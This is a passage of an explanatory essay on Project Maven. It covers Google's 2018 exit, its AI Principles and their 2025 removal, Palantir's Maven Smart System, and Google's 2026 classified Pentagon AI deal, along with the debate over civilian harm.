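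Three children were running out to greet Ahmadi when the missile struck. Detection software might have spotted them before the crew did, which would have helped if they were visible early enough for the crew to hold fire. A tool like the map might have helped more by showing that the car's journeys that day were part of an aid worker's routine. But it might equally have linked the car to a suspicious address and made the crew more confident in their error.

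A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thought this was easy to dispute if taken literally, since software can spot civilians whom people miss. Maven had at least one such success in Somalia, where an algorithm noticed someone hiding in bushes during an American raid after every human screener had missed them. That could have saved an American soldier, but it is less clear whether it helped the person hiding. The engineer's complaint was partly that "lives" might refer to people in either position.

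Another Maven team member, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Early Maven software is a counterexample, because more than half of its detections were wrong.

Even software that made each strike safer could increase the total number of civilian deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 strikes kill 20 civilians. Better intelligence halves the rate to 10 deaths per 100 strikes, but it also makes targets so easy to find that commanders order 300 strikes, and the total rises to 30. Kraus raises the same possibility but leaves the net effect on civilian deaths open.

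Investigators could test the Kabul claim. They would run the recorded video through the Maven software of 2021 and see what it marked and when. They would then show the video to analysts who did not recognise the case, giving only half of them the software's labels, and ask whether they would strike. The test would have to include recordings of cars that did carry bombs, because otherwise a tool that simply made analysts hesitate would look perfect. It would not show whether Google's departure had caused any delay.

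To test the general claim, the military would need to compare similar units with and without Maven, counting the strikes and the civilians killed in each. It would also need someone independent to decide who was a civilian, since a rule that treats every adult man as a militant would make almost any system look precise. Some of the records may exist, because people told Manson that newer systems tag every piece of data so investigators can trace a decision afterwards. She said the military would also have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

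## Google's decision not to renew, and what it changed

On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene told Google Cloud staff at their Friday morning meeting, known as the "weather report", that the company would not renew its Maven contract. People familiar with her remarks told The Intercept that Google would continue the work until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. Google declined to comment. The Intercept linked the decision to pressure that had been growing since March.

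The employees had asked for more than non-renewal. Their letter called on Sundar Pichai to cancel the project, and the contract still had about ten of its 18 months to run. Maven spread to over 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, according to Kraus, and Google's algorithms stayed in use there until the contract ended. Greene also did not promise that Google would turn down other military AI contracts.

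### The AI Principles of June 2018

Google published its AI Principles six days later. Pichai listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. Two of the four are relevant to Maven. Google ruled out weapons and anything else made mainly to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury, as well as technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai added that Google would continue to work with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

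It is hard to tell whether these rules would have stopped the map tool. A map that an officer uses to get coordinates for a strike comes close to "directly" facilitating injury, but Google could have argued that the map's main purpose was intelligence. The surveillance rule depended on norms that Google did not name. Armies routinely film foreign cities in wartime, so a lenient reading could have allowed a tool for watching a whole city. The employees had wanted Google to promise never to build "warfare technology", which would have left much less room for argument.

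Google also said it would consider whether it was offering general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing something custom. The distinction between general-purpose and custom work soon became useful to the company. Training a detector for Maven was custom work, while renting out computers is about as general-purpose as a service can be.

### The algorithms and the cloud service

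In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told employees in an email obtained by The Intercept that an unnamed technology company would take over the Maven work. The company would run "some workloads" on Google's ordinary cloud platform, which Walker described as a "basic compute service, rather than Cloud AI". Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the company, and Walker presented the handover as consistent with the AI Principles.

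Google may have continued to host the kind of software its employees had objected to, and possibly the software its own engineers had written, because a rented server can run an object detector regardless of who wrote it. That depends on which workloads the new contractor ran on Google's servers, and Walker did not specify them. He also did not say how Google would be paid.

The new contractor was probably Xnor.ai, a small startup. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that Xnor.ai kept Google's algorithms going for Maven after Google left. Apple bought the startup in early 2020 and ended its Maven work, which took Google's algorithms out of the project roughly a year after Google's contract ended.

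Amazon and Microsoft supplied much of the AI that Maven used. Even if Google's detectors had survived, they would probably have needed a lot of retraining. Manson said that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks in snow.

### Cukor takes the map to Palantir

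Drew Cukor still wanted his "Google Earth for war" after Google decided not to renew, so he called Palantir, a data-analysis firm whose software he had helped bring to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. The software had been popular there. Kraus says it gained 250 users within eight weeks and once revealed that American forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

Palantir was reluctant at first. Manson told Hendrix that the company wanted to do the data analysis and had little interest in making a "fancy user interface". It was also sceptical of AI, and Aki Jain, one of its senior engineers, credited Cukor with changing that. Palantir then spent six months developing a pilot in competition with other companies, some of which dropped out. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir, which he strongly denies. As Manson understands it, nobody upheld the accusation, but she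 thinks he always expected Palantir to win.

The pilot became the Maven Smart System. Palantir earned little from it in the early years, but the company needed the work because its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down. A member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

### What the Maven Smart System shows

The Maven Smart System shows its operator a digital map. On Fresh Air, Manson said that "something like Google Earth" gives a first idea of the display, and that the military values it for the intelligence it receives. She cited more than 160 data feeds in that interview and about 179 when she spoke to Bateman. The feeds include signals intelligence and some open sources. Computer vision marks possible targets on the map, and the system also shows where American forces are. By 2026 the military had added Anthropic's large language model,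 Claude, which helps with planning, matching weapons to targets and the steps that lead up to a commander's approval.

The system's first big test was in Ukraine in 2022, and it started badly. Data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times before reaching the screen, often causing delays of eight seconds, and the detectors needed retraining on pictures of Russian equipment. By May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing the Ukrainians "points of interest". Its officers preferred that phrase to "targets" because the United States did not want to appear to be fighting Russia. According to Kraus, the corps shared 70 on some days, and the record was 267. In one case the Ukrainians hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it. A senior commander still gave the system a C-plus as late as 2023.

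During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reported striking 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. Central Command has confirmed using several AI tools but has not named this one. Manson has reported separately that the Maven Smart System is among them, though she cautioned that the pace of the strikes is not necessarily due to AI.

A missile also hit a girls' school in southern Iran on the first day of the war and killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. A preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. In late March it was still unknown whether Maven had played any part. The case is still relevant to any map meant to show everything associated with a building, because a record can describe what the building was ten years ago.

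The Maven Smart System shares the map tool's main idea, which is to put intelligence from many places onto a map and let the user select a point to learn more. They also had the same customer, and Cukor described to Palantir the white dots and coordinates he had hoped to get from Google. But he seems to have passed on only an idea, and Manson does not suggest that Palantir received any of Google's code or designs.

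It is harder to check whether the Maven Smart System shares the feature that made the emails alarming, the ability to click on a building. Manson's interviews describe dots, feeds and targets, but not whether an operator can select a house and see a history of everyone who has visited it. The Pentagon has withheld its records on Google's work and uses the Maven Smart System on classified networks, so outsiders can't compare Google's tool with the current system.

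### Google drops its pledges

Google returned to military work gradually. In November 2021, Wired ran the headline "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon", which Senator Markey's office later cited in a letter to the company. Google then won a share of JWCC, a $9 billion military cloud computing contract, and supplied its Gemini models to Pentagon staff, according to The Next Web.

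On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the revision in a post titled *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was a global competition to lead it. They said democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

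The post did not mention the pledges. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, Fortune (2025) reported. The new text calls for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google also kept its test of whether a project needs custom research or uses widely available technology. It removed the list of things it would refuse to build whatever the benefits. Markey's office called the replacement wording "vague".

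### The 2026 agreement on classified networks

In April 2026, Google amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work, a spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). A person familiar with the deal said the two sides signed it at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April. Employees sent Pichai a letter opposing it the same day.

The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reported more than 560 signatures, and The Next Web reported that over 20 of the signatories were directors or vice presidents. The signatories asked Google to reject all classified work because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This argument was stronger than it would have been in 2018, when Google's engineers were building a particular product and meeting the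 analysts who would use it. Manson has found that a company supplying AI to a classified network never sees everything the military does with it.

The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The agreement states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that interfere with a lawful use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote that Google had accepted that it "can't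 veto usage".

Under these terms, the Pentagon could use Gemini in the Maven Smart System, much as it has used Claude. Google would then be helping to run a system that descends from the map it declined to finish.

Google defended the agreement by saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud firms that support national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight firms, including Google, that it had cleared for its classified networks. Anthropic had refused the "all lawful purposes" language, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, so Google's managers also knew that refusing could bring a similar penalty.

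The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with more than 4,600 in 2018. Google kept the deal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in August Google's Gemini models were still in the Pentagon's general AI portal, where ChatGPT and Grok joined them.

Some employees left. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Turner published an account of the failed campaign, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, in July. Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori took sick leave and holiday from the day after Google announced the agreement, then resigned in October. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff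 Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke that month to several others who had left DeepMind or were leaving.

Laura Nolan (not the Fortune reporter of the same surname) is a former employee who resigned over Maven. She thinks workers have less influence than in 2018. Layoffs have made them easier to ignore. Google also closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, where the Maven protest had spread. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

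The product had changed too. In 2018 Google needed engineers willing to build something for Maven, but in 2026 it was selling access to existing models, so an engineer who refused to help could do much less to delay delivery.

### What the protest achieved

The protest was fairly effective at changing company policy. Google published its limits on weapons and surveillance within a week of Greene's announcement and kept them for more than six years. Fortune's Nolan writes that the backlash made the company wary of any project for the American defence industry. The limits were narrower than the employees wanted, and Google was selling to the Pentagon again well before it dropped them. But someone who joined DeepMind in 2020 to work on AI could point to a written promise about weapons, which Google probably would not have made without the protest. However, Google could withdraw that promise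 as easily as it had made it.

After Google left, most of the Pentagon's Maven work went to other companies. Kraus observes that Microsoft and Amazon "were happy to take its place", and Palantir built the map. This is a serious objection to the protest if it aimed to keep AI out of targeting, as the academics who supported the employees hoped. The objection is weaker against an employee who simply did not want to take part, because that person's refusal succeeded even though someone else did the job. Replacement wasn't automatic either, since Apple's purchase of Xnor.ai took a second supplier away from Maven within a year.

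The protest might still have delayed something useful. Palantir's system did help Ukraine defend itself, and an earlier version might have been better prepared for snow and Russian tanks. But the dates limit how long that delay could have been. There is little evidence that Google had a working map, but even if it had finished a usable one on the last day of its contract, in March 2019, that would have been only nine to 21 months before the 18th Airborne Corps began testing Palantir's system for targeting in 2020. The Army would have spent part of that time testing Google's version. Cukor might also have waited longer for Google, because he never got the team he wanted there.

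Maven was slow for many other reasons. Its staff had to fit algorithms onto military systems that predated cloud computing, with a security check at every step. The service members who volunteered to label images did so inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, resisted the software for years.

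The Maven team member who blamed Google's resistance for the Kabul deaths in 2021 was talking about AI on drone video. The case that Google delayed that work is even weaker. The military kept using Google's detectors throughout the protest and for about a year after the contract ended. Google's engineers might have improved them in that time, but the interruption came when Apple bought Xnor.ai.
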